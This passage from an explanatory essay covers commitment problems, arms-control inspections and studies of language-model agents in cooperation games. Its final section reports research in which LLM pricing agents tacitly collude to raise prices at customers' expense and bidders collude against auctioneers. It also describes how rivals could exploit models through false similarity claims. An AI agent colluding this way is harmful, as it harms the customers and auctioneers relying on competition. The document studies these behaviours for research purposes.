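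However, B can't be relied on to honor that split. From the second year on, 400 is left to divide, and B could expect 0.7 × 400 − 10 = 270 by fighting. B will never settle for less than that over those four years, so A can get at most 130. Even if B gives A the entire 100 in the first year, the most it can credibly promise A is 230 in total.

| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **War in the first year** | 340 | 140 | 480 |
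| **The best peace B can credibly offer A** | 230 | 270 | 500 |

A therefore attacks, although neither side has misjudged anything and both know the war is wasteful. B would promise A more, but once B was strong it would have no reason to keep the promise. A smaller shift in power would not cause a war. If A's later chance of winning is *p*, the most B can credibly leave A is 110 + 400*p*, which is at least 340 when *p* is 0.575 or more.

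If B is growing stronger because it is building weapons, it could agree not to build them, so that A's chance of winning stayed at 0.7. A could then take 70 of each year's 100 and B could take 30, and neither would gain by fighting in any year. A would need to be able to check that B was not arming.

### How much should inspectors see?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that checking compliance is the main obstacle to arms control. They point out that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, mostly without agreed limits. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can always let its rival inspect it to prove that it isn't arming.

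In one model, one state might arm and its rival wants to stop it. Without a deal, the first state arms to get better terms from the rival. The rival tolerates this, arms in response or attacks, and all three responses waste resources. Under a deal, the rival offers better terms in advance and withdraws them if it catches the first state arming. The first state is more tempted to cheat if it could arm quickly or if the new weapons would greatly shift the balance of power. The greater the temptation, the more likely detection has to be, so the deal needs a minimum level of transparency.

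Sometimes satellites and spies are enough to tell whether a state is arming. If they aren't, the state has to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to arm. With good enough inspections, the rival would not need to trust the other side, because it would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have done without a deal.

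But inspectors also see things that could make an attack more likely to succeed, such as where the air defenses are and how few shells are in the depot. In the example above, suppose B admits inspectors in the first year and A learns enough to raise its chance of winning. A can expect 280 over the last four years under the 70–30 split, but it would get more by attacking once its chance of winning exceeds 0.725. B can therefore safely accept only a limited level of transparency, and if A needs more than that, no deal is possible. The inspections solve one commitment problem but create another, because A can't promise not to use what it learns.

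The theory implies that some weapons are much easier to limit than others. Warships are large and look nothing like merchant ships, so a limit on them may not need inspectors. Cyber weapons are easy to hide and hard to tell from civilian software. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already faces a hundred.

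### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its work before, and inspectors discovered important parts of it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, so only very intrusive inspections would have been convincing. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide a weapons program, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also handled his personal security. The United States was helping Iraqis who were trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.

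Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to these sites. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would put the regime at risk. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war. This seems too confident, since Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, and the United States might have wanted Saddam gone even if he had proved he was disarmed. But they make a strong case that a state with nothing to hide may still have good reason to keep inspectors out.

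Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, and countries with conscription could expand their armies just as fast. Inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies had shown in Germany after 1918. Britain refused them because its stocks of war material had fallen, in the Admiralty's words, to "a dangerously low level". It feared revealing the shortage to its enemies and also to France, which was relying on a British promise of protection and might stop believing it.

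During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union failed in 1964 to agree on a freeze of their missile forces, partly because neither would accept the inspections it required. By 1972 both could count launchers by satellite, and they signed the SALT I agreement, which required no inspections. The agreement limited launchers because satellites could not detect the missiles themselves.

Satellites were not enough to monitor the medium-range missiles that the two sides discussed in the 1980s, because these traveled on trucks and could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but its officials then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in America. They nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory.

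Washington and Moscow made inspections acceptable by limiting what inspectors could see. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned medium-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the SS-25, which was made in the same plant. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages, so the Americans designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that could tell them apart without anyone opening the canisters. This helped make the treaty possible. New START similarly let the host cover a missile's warheads as long as inspectors could still count them.

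The INF case also shows a weakness in the theory. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections partly because they decided that their generals had been hiding disorder in the army rather than military secrets. When the Politburo discussed inspections of Soviet troops in Europe, the head of the general staff warned that the Americans would "see all that shame". The leaders' opinion of the risk from inspections had changed more than the risk itself. If the theory depends on what leaders believe about inspections, it is hard to rule out that they changed their minds because they already wanted a treaty.

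### When enemies do agree

Agreements between hostile states are rare, but not extremely so. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to make agreements when political upheaval in one of them makes its intentions less certain. States that are sure their rival would cheat sign nothing. Suppose a government needs at least a 25% chance that its rival will comply, as South did in the repeated spy swap at δ = 0.8. If new leaders take power in the rival state and the government's estimate rises from 10% to 40%, it still thinks cheating is more likely than not, but an agreement is now worth the risk. Vaynman expects such a government to insist on strong monitoring. States on good terms that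 have been restraining themselves informally may also respond to uncertainty with an agreement, writing the rules down and adding some light reporting when one of them becomes less predictable.

At a meeting with Ronald Reagan in September 1987, his advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Soviet officials had been asking similar questions about Reagan, whose popularity had fallen after the Iran–Contra scandal. Three months later the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which included some of the most intrusive inspections they had ever accepted. Vaynman thinks the doubts probably helped. This fits her earlier explanation, since doubt may have made a deal worth attempting while the X-ray device made it safe. We can't tell from one treaty how much each contributed.

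### Would they have done it anyway?

Some scholars and officials think that arms treaties only record what powerful states already wanted to do. When the US Senate debated New START in 2010, critics argued that Russia would reduce its forces with or without the treaty. The 2018 figures partly support this. Russia declared 527 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the limit of 700, so that limit probably did not constrain it.

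The limits did affect the United States, which declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in total. It had converted some submarine launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted, and Russia complained about how it had converted them.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are harder for the skeptics to explain. For over a decade the great powers spent less on large warships but kept competing in other weapons. If they had lost interest in arming, spending on those weapons should have fallen too.

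Secret violations are further evidence against the skeptical view. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that the Soviet Union built a radar that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited, and encrypted missile test data it was supposed to share. A state that had agreed only to what it wanted anyway would have had no reason to do either. They also note that these violations did not end the treaties, and that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty while the violations were unresolved. Violations can still end a treaty, as when the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 over Russian violations.

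A treaty can also be useful by providing information, even when its limits change nobody's plans. Even if Russia was going to cut its forces anyway, the United States needed to know that it had, or it might have built weapons to match an arsenal that didn't exist. Egel and Vaynman give a similar example from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010, but the treaty still gave it important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014.

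The end of New START offers a new test of the skeptics' view, which implies that both arsenals should stay about the same size without the treaty. In July 2026, Russia's envoy in Geneva claimed that the United States had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to service and refit aircraft to carry nuclear weapons (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*, a Russian state media report). Even if this is true, it shows only that the United States is ready to expand its arsenal, not that it has done so. Without inspections or data exchanges, each side will also find it harder to tell whether the other is expanding.

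## Do AI agents cooperate with rival AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act for someone, for instance by buying supplies or negotiating a contract. Agents that work for different people can face the same dilemmas as hostile governments. Researchers can rerun an encounter between agents as often as they like, changing one rule at a time, whereas they cannot rerun an arms race without its treaties.

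Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which they entered twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points and tried every possible match-up in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs are those of the spy swap.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
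- **Public goods:** three players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three get equal shares whether or not they paid in.
- **Trust:** an investor decides whether to hand 4 more points to a partner who will quadruple them, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds.

The models played each game once in its original form, and then under added rules. Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with δ = 0.8, and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met a new partner every round and saw what that partner had recently done. A fuller version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done, and what those players' own partners had done. Under mediation and contracts, which work much like the schemes available to North and South, the models proposed mediators or contracts and voted on which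 to use.

A score of 0 means the players earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and 1 means they earned what they would have if everyone had cooperated. The columns for single games show the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, converted to this scale.

| Added rules | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
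| **None** | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| **Reputation** | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| **Reputation, fuller histories** | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

With no added rules, every model defected nearly all the time except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Contracts recovered 80% of the gains that defection would have lost. Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but recovered only about a third of the possible gains in the other two games.

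### Why equal theory gave unequal results

In theory, nearly all of these rules should be enough. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some other outcome to an equilibrium of a game, then repetition, reputation with fuller histories, mediation and contracts can each sustain that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, δ must also be high enough. The proofs all use some version of grim trigger.

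Under the reputation mechanism, each player keeps track of who is in good standing. Everyone starts that way, and a player loses its standing by defecting on a partner who still has it. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect on the rest. Punishing a cheat therefore doesn't harm a player's standing, but others need the fuller histories to recognize the punishment, because a short record shows only that a player defected last round, not why. With short records, Tewolde and colleagues could prove that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but not that it is subgame-perfect.

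The experiment cut off all histories after three rounds, and the paper proves only the weaker result for this case too. Three rounds should still be enough to deter a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gains 1 immediately, but if every partner who sees the defection punishes it, the player loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 over the next three rounds.

However, universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, so the models still had to guess what the others would do. A contract can remove the need to guess by making cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player does, and 81% of the contracts the models proposed in the prisoner's dilemma did this. Because the models voted on the proposals, one good contract was often enough for everyone.

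Mediation left more room for mistakes. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and GPT-4o sometimes identified a dominant action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Under the reputation rules, each model had to interpret a stranger's history, and 58% of the models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players. The models also had little incentive to build a good reputation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, but cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

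Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that agents can see the effects of some mechanisms more easily than others. The fuller histories made matters worse, which fits this explanation. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because contracts and mediation came with a round of proposals and votes, while the reputation systems gave the models no way to agree on how to treat a partner's record. A vote on norms might have helped, as chatting did for the people in Boczoń and colleagues' experiment. Tewolde accepts that other versions of the mechanisms could produce a different ranking.

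Other models may not cooperate more with fixed partners than with changing ones. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested smaller open models, and most cooperated at least as much with changing partners as with fixed ones, while people in the comparison data cooperated more with fixed partners.

### When the better-scoring models spread

Users will probably drop agents that earn little and copy those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this over 1,000 steps, starting with equal numbers of each model and making those that scored above average more common. Without added rules, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition it rose to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts to almost exactly 1. They did not run this simulation for reputation.

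GPT-4o's results in the prisoner's dilemma show why selection worked in opposite directions. It scored lowest both without added rules and with a mediator, so selection would work against it in both cases. Without added rules, it averaged 0.72 points while the other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28, because it sometimes cooperated with models that defected. With a mediator, it averaged 1.31 while the others averaged between 1.75 and 2.08, because it often failed to cooperate through an arrangement that would have given it 2 points.

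This is encouraging, but no new strategy could appear in the simulation, and none of the six entrants had been designed to exploit the others. The result also depends on whom the agents compete with. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found this using a different game and mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20.

In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. A player who pays a fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group should therefore reach the target when *p* is above one half and pay nothing when it is below.

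Within a group, players who contribute less end up with more on average, unless a catastrophe is certain to leave them all with nothing. When the simulated population was a single group, selection therefore favored the model that contributed least. At *p* = 0.9, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30, with agents meeting in random groups, selection at moderate and high risk favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. Selection seems more likely to help cooperation when agents compete with a wider population than when they compete only with their own partners.

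CoopEval has other limitations. Its models, which newer ones have since replaced, played for points in games with a handful of possible moves. Each match-up ran only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single pairing. The averages still have a margin of error of ±0.14 for repetition and ±0.08 for mediation, so we can't be sure which of the two works better. The gap between contracts and reputation is much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

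### Do models calculate or follow habits?

Newer models also score low without added rules. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Eight of them, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them played over several rounds. The models behaved much alike in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did, and the trend across generations differed between developers. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's "Mini" models fell from 50%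 for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 57% with Gemini 3.

Gemini 3 Flash is also one of the models that almost always defected in CoopEval's single encounters, so the difference must come partly from the set-up. Affonso's games usually lasted several rounds, and the study's sample prompt gives the rules, payoffs and history but no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points.

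Huynh and colleagues tested whether stating a player's goal in the prompt changes how much AI models pay into a shared pool. With no risk of a catastrophe, paying into the pool only wastes money, but under a neutrally worded prompt Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 18 units on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 20. When the prompt added that nothing mattered except the player's own cash, they paid 0.3 and 1.4. Grok 4.20 hardly changed and paid about 37 of its 40 units.

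When the risk was above zero, most models' contributions changed little with its size. Several models could correctly identify which plan gave the higher payoff at a given risk, but contributed the same amount whatever the risk. When the goal was stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted its contribution, from 8 units at a 10% risk to 20 at a 90% risk.

Models that cooperate out of habit can do well in groups of their own copies but fail when grouped with other models. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the payment target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, even when the group was exactly one round of payments short.

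The models also behaved differently in the last round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, where both players knew there would be ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, much like the selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who protects its reputation until the end. An opponent who knows which model it faces can exploit Claude in the last round without risking retaliation, but would have to defect a round earlier to exploit Gemini.

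### When repetition or memory doesn't help

Repetition greatly increased cooperation in CoopEval, but the models did not respond to it as people do. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 had little effect on their cooperation. Cooperation is an equilibrium at both values, but *p\**, the confidence in the other player that a cooperator needs, falls from 0.43 to 0.11. In human experiments, differences of that size affect cooperation. The models may have recognized that the game was repeated and cooperated without working out how much future rounds were worth.

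Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, report that ten rounds of play did not reliably make GPT-4o more cooperative than a single round, and often made it less so. Their agents knew the number of rounds, and the comparison uses only the tenth, when defection can no longer be punished, so the result is weak evidence against the general claim that repetition encourages cooperation. Other models behaved differently. Even when assigned selfish personalities rather than cooperative ones, DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated at least 88% of the time in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma in most conditions.

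A more serious problem appears when agents can remember a long history. In theory, players who remember more can sustain at least as much cooperation, since they can ignore what they don't need. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models against copies of themselves in four games. They varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Each game had a 99% chance of continuing after each round, up to a limit of 500 rounds.

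In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the model was shown more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of rounds when shown two past rounds and in 21% when shown 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

Liu and colleagues think that one stray defection provokes retaliation, and that both then stay in the history the models read for dozens of rounds, provoking more retaliation. To test whether the length of the text was the cause instead, they kept it the same but replaced the true history with an invented one in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so length cannot be the only cause, though a model that sees only cooperation has an obvious reason to cooperate.

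They also retrained one model, Mistral-7B, on samples of reasoning about long-term consequences. When it could see 80 rounds of play, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points, depending on the game, including in games the training had not covered. However, 98% of the samples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate as well as to think ahead. Removing step-by-step reasoning also often reduced the decline in cooperation. Human players coped with accidental defections by being slow to punish, and some of these models might do better with a similar rule than with a complete record of play.

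### Learning to cooperate through extortion

Programs that learn only from their own scores usually end up defecting against each other, even in repeated games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got a different result by varying the opponents. They trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random, and was not given the opponent's type.

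The networks learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues trained them only against other learners or told them what kind of opponent they had. The researchers traced the cause in three steps.

1. They trained a network against the fixed strategies alone. It learned to work out within a few rounds what its opponent was doing, and to respond in whatever way paid best.
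2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, as Press and Dyson's strategies extort an opponent that adapts.
3. They set two extortionate networks against each other and let both go on learning. Each pushed the other toward cooperating, and both became more cooperative.

Unlike two extortioners with fixed strategies, these networks escaped joint defection because each could still adapt to pressure from the other. A network trained against a population of identical learners doesn't need to learn to adapt, so it never becomes susceptible to that pressure. Language models also adapt to their input and train on varied material, so Weis and colleagues expect the same method to work on language models. They haven't shown this yet, since their networks were far smaller and played only one game.

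### When both sides use the same model

Two rival agents may run on the same language model, or on models that reason in similar ways. Suppose North believes that South will match North's choice with probability *b*, and will otherwise keep its captive. North then expects 2*b* from releasing its captive. If North keeps its captive, South is certain to keep its own, and North gets 1. On this reasoning, North should cooperate when *b* is above one half.

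Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because North's choice is evidence of what South will do but doesn't cause it. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models act on it by telling each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time when the similarity score was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores.

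Such cooperation would be easy to abuse. Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were just random noise, so a rival might be able to get them to cooperate by falsely claiming to be similar to them.

The philosophical dispute disappears if one company controls the advice on both sides. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, analyze companies whose AI systems advise many clients, where each company tries to maximize its clients' total payoff. Suppose a company advises a fraction *p* of the governments on each side of many one-off spy swaps. Each time it tells a client to release a captive, the client loses 1 and the other government gains 2. The other government is also a client with probability *p*, so the company's clients together gain 2*p* − 1 on average, and the company should recommend cooperation when *p* is above one half.

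If one company advises 90% of governments to cooperate and a competitor advises the rest, the competitor does best to recommend defection. The large company's clients then average a payoff of 1.8, compared with 1 if everyone defected, and the competitor's clients average 2.8. Shaki and colleagues prove that in any prisoner's dilemma, the clients of a company with a large enough market share do worse than its smaller rival's clients. If each company advises only one side, shared advice doesn't change the possible outcomes of a single encounter.

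They also prove a folk theorem for companies that face each other repeatedly. If the companies are patient enough, they can follow a plan that brings them as close as they like to any set of feasible payoffs that gives each company more than it could secure alone. No company could gain more than a tiny amount by departing from that plan.

The companies can see how many clients defected, but not who advised them, so it is hard to know whom to punish. The proof solves this by putting the companies under review one at a time. A company under review occasionally runs a test at a secret, random time, telling all its clients to make the same unexpected move. If it advises 30% of all clients, its test can make at most 30% of all clients defect. If another company secretly tells some of its own clients to defect and happens to do so during the test, the total might reach 35%, which the company under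 review couldn't have caused alone. The others then clear the company under review and move on to the next one. If the company under review is cheating, it produces too many unexpected moves over time, and the others punish it for a fixed period.

The theorem assumes that clients always follow the advice they get and don't switch companies, and that every company knows the others' market shares. Shaki and colleagues present it as a possible future rather than a description of current AI companies, which mostly train their models to help one user at a time.

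## When do competitors collude instead of checking each other?

The AI companies in Shaki and colleagues' folk theorem could keep payoffs high for the governments they advise. If their clients were rival shops, a similar plan would keep prices high at the shoppers' expense.

Collusion is cooperation between rivals when someone else relies on their rivalry for protection. Shoppers rely on sellers to undercut each other, and an auctioneer relies on bidders to outbid each other. A factory owner may send two inspectors so that each will report the other for taking a bribe. These people aren't players in the game between the rivals, so their losses don't appear in either rival's payoff. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party", but sellers can also collude openly, by watching each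 other's posted prices.

### A cartel of two

Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, use a market in which two sellers offer similar products that each cost 2 to make. A seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 1,400 − 200*p* + 100*r* units. In the competitive equilibrium both charge 6, but their combined profit would be highest if both charged 8. If one charges 8, the other earns the most by undercutting it at 6.5.

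| | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 6** | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| **Both charge 8** | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| **First charges 6.5, second charges 8** | 4,050 | 2,700 |

If both sellers play grim trigger, they can hold the price at 8 when δ is at least (4,050 − 3,600)/(4,050 − 3,200), or about 0.53. The cartel earns the sellers an extra 800 a month in total and costs their customers 2,800. Customers pay 2,400 more for the 1,200 units they still buy. They lose the other 400 because they no longer buy 400 units that were worth more to them than the old price.

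The conditions that help hostile governments keep an agreement also help sellers keep this one:

- **Visible moves:** At δ = 0.9, a secret discount doesn't pay if the rival discovers it after six months (0.9⁶ is 0.531), but it does if the rival takes seven. A rule that makes sellers publish their prices could therefore hurt the shoppers it was supposed to help.
- **Frequent contact:** Suppose the sellers value next year's profit at half of this year's. If they set prices once a year, δ is 0.5 and the cartel fails. If they set them every month, δ is about 0.94 and it holds easily.
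- **Few players:** If *n* sellers offer identical products, each gets 1/*n* of the cartel's profit but could take nearly all of it for one round by undercutting slightly. If a price war would then leave everyone with nothing, the cartel needs a δ of at least 1 − 1/*n*. That is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.
- **Easy retaliation:** A seller with no spare stock can't take customers back by cutting its price, so its rival has less to fear.

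In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several of these conditions on sellers run by the language model DeepSeek-R1. They made the sellers patient or short-sighted by prompting them to maximize profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
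| **Two, one with less data on past prices** | 7% |
| **Three patient** | 36% |
| **Four patient** | 11% |
| **Five patient** | 3% |

Most of this fits the theory, but a third seller made the overcharge larger. Part of the reason may be that extra sellers can widen the gap between the competitive price and the monopoly price, which leaves more room to overcharge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) analyzes a similar market, in which going from two sellers to four lowers the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.05. The three sellers also took longer than two to reach a high price.

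### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that pricing programs could learn to collude without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. After long training, two programs charged more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other punished it, and then both returned to the high price.

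Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German gas stations with a single local competitor. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Q-learning is slow and costly to train, and competitors can easily exploit it, so many people doubted that firms would use it to set prices. Language models need no extra training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in a market like Calvano's. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written. It was told to maximize long-run profit, but not how demand worked or who its competitor was. The agents could not send each other messages.

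Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two prompts, which differed by only a few lines. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second mentioned that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. The product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. With the second prompt, the average price at the end was 1.69, or 15% above the competitive price. With the first, it was higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to a monopolist's.

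When asked, the agents with the first prompt also said that lower prices sell more. The prompts therefore seem to have changed the agents' focus rather than their knowledge. When Fish and colleagues repeated the first condition in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, which is 22% above the competitive price, so the problem has persisted as models have improved.

Prompts had a similar effect in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally. With a prompt stating that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense. With a prompt stating that higher bids win more often, it was 0.6%.

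### Fear of a price war

The agents' plans may partly explain the high prices. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the plans affected prices, they returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. This raised the price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

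Fear of price wars raises prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. The 239 sentences came from a total of 88,419, so other habits probably matter too.

Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones hardly changed the average price, and they mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often. The instruction should have weakened collusion, because it amounts to lowering δ. Keppo and colleagues did get competitive prices from pairs of short-sighted sellers, so a stronger instruction may work.

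An agent can expect a price war that its rival would never start. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether sellers actually punish price cuts. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the other seller's response with what it did in the original. Even a seller that maximizes only its current profit will lower its price by about 29% to 44% of the rival's cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

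Tran and Yu tested nine prompted language models as sellers, and only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price, by matching the cut almost exactly. Even so, only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel, and undercutting it may still have been profitable. Some of the other models seem to have charged high prices because they misread the market. Their prices changed when the researchers rescaled the currency, which would make no difference to a seller who understood the game.

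Customers pay too much whether or not sellers punish price cuts, but the remedy may differ. A new competitor that undercuts everyone could end the high prices if nobody punishes, while sellers in an enforced cartel would fight back. Profits alone aren't enough to tell the two situations apart. In another experiment, Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep its price high but never to punish. When they trained it against a rival that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine runs. Each version earned the same cartel profits when it played against a copy of itself.

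### Different models and shared advisers

Lee tested whether collusion could be prevented by having competitors use AI from different companies. The test used markets of four sellers and cheap models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% with DeepSeek. With GPT-5 Nano they captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

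On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Only a market with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive. Adding Gemini tended to make collusion worse because it opened with the highest price and settled at the highest price. Claude and DeepSeek earned more than Gemini in mixed markets by charging slightly less, so the seller that leads prices upward may not profit most. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that pairing a large model with a smaller one left the overcharge at 21%, although pairing a language model with a Q-learning program reduced it to 2–8%.

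Sellers may also get their advice from the same model. Suppose the model recommends one of the two prices to each seller in the market with prices of 6 and 8, and gives both sellers the same price with probability *c*. A seller that charges 8 earns 3,600 if its rival also charges 8 and 2,400 otherwise, or 2,400 + 1,200*c* on average. A seller that charges 6 earns 3,200 if its rival also charges 6 and 4,000 otherwise, or 4,000 − 800*c* on average. When *c* is above 0.8, the high price looks more profitable in the model's records. A model that learns from those records will recommend the high price more often, even if collusion is not its goal.

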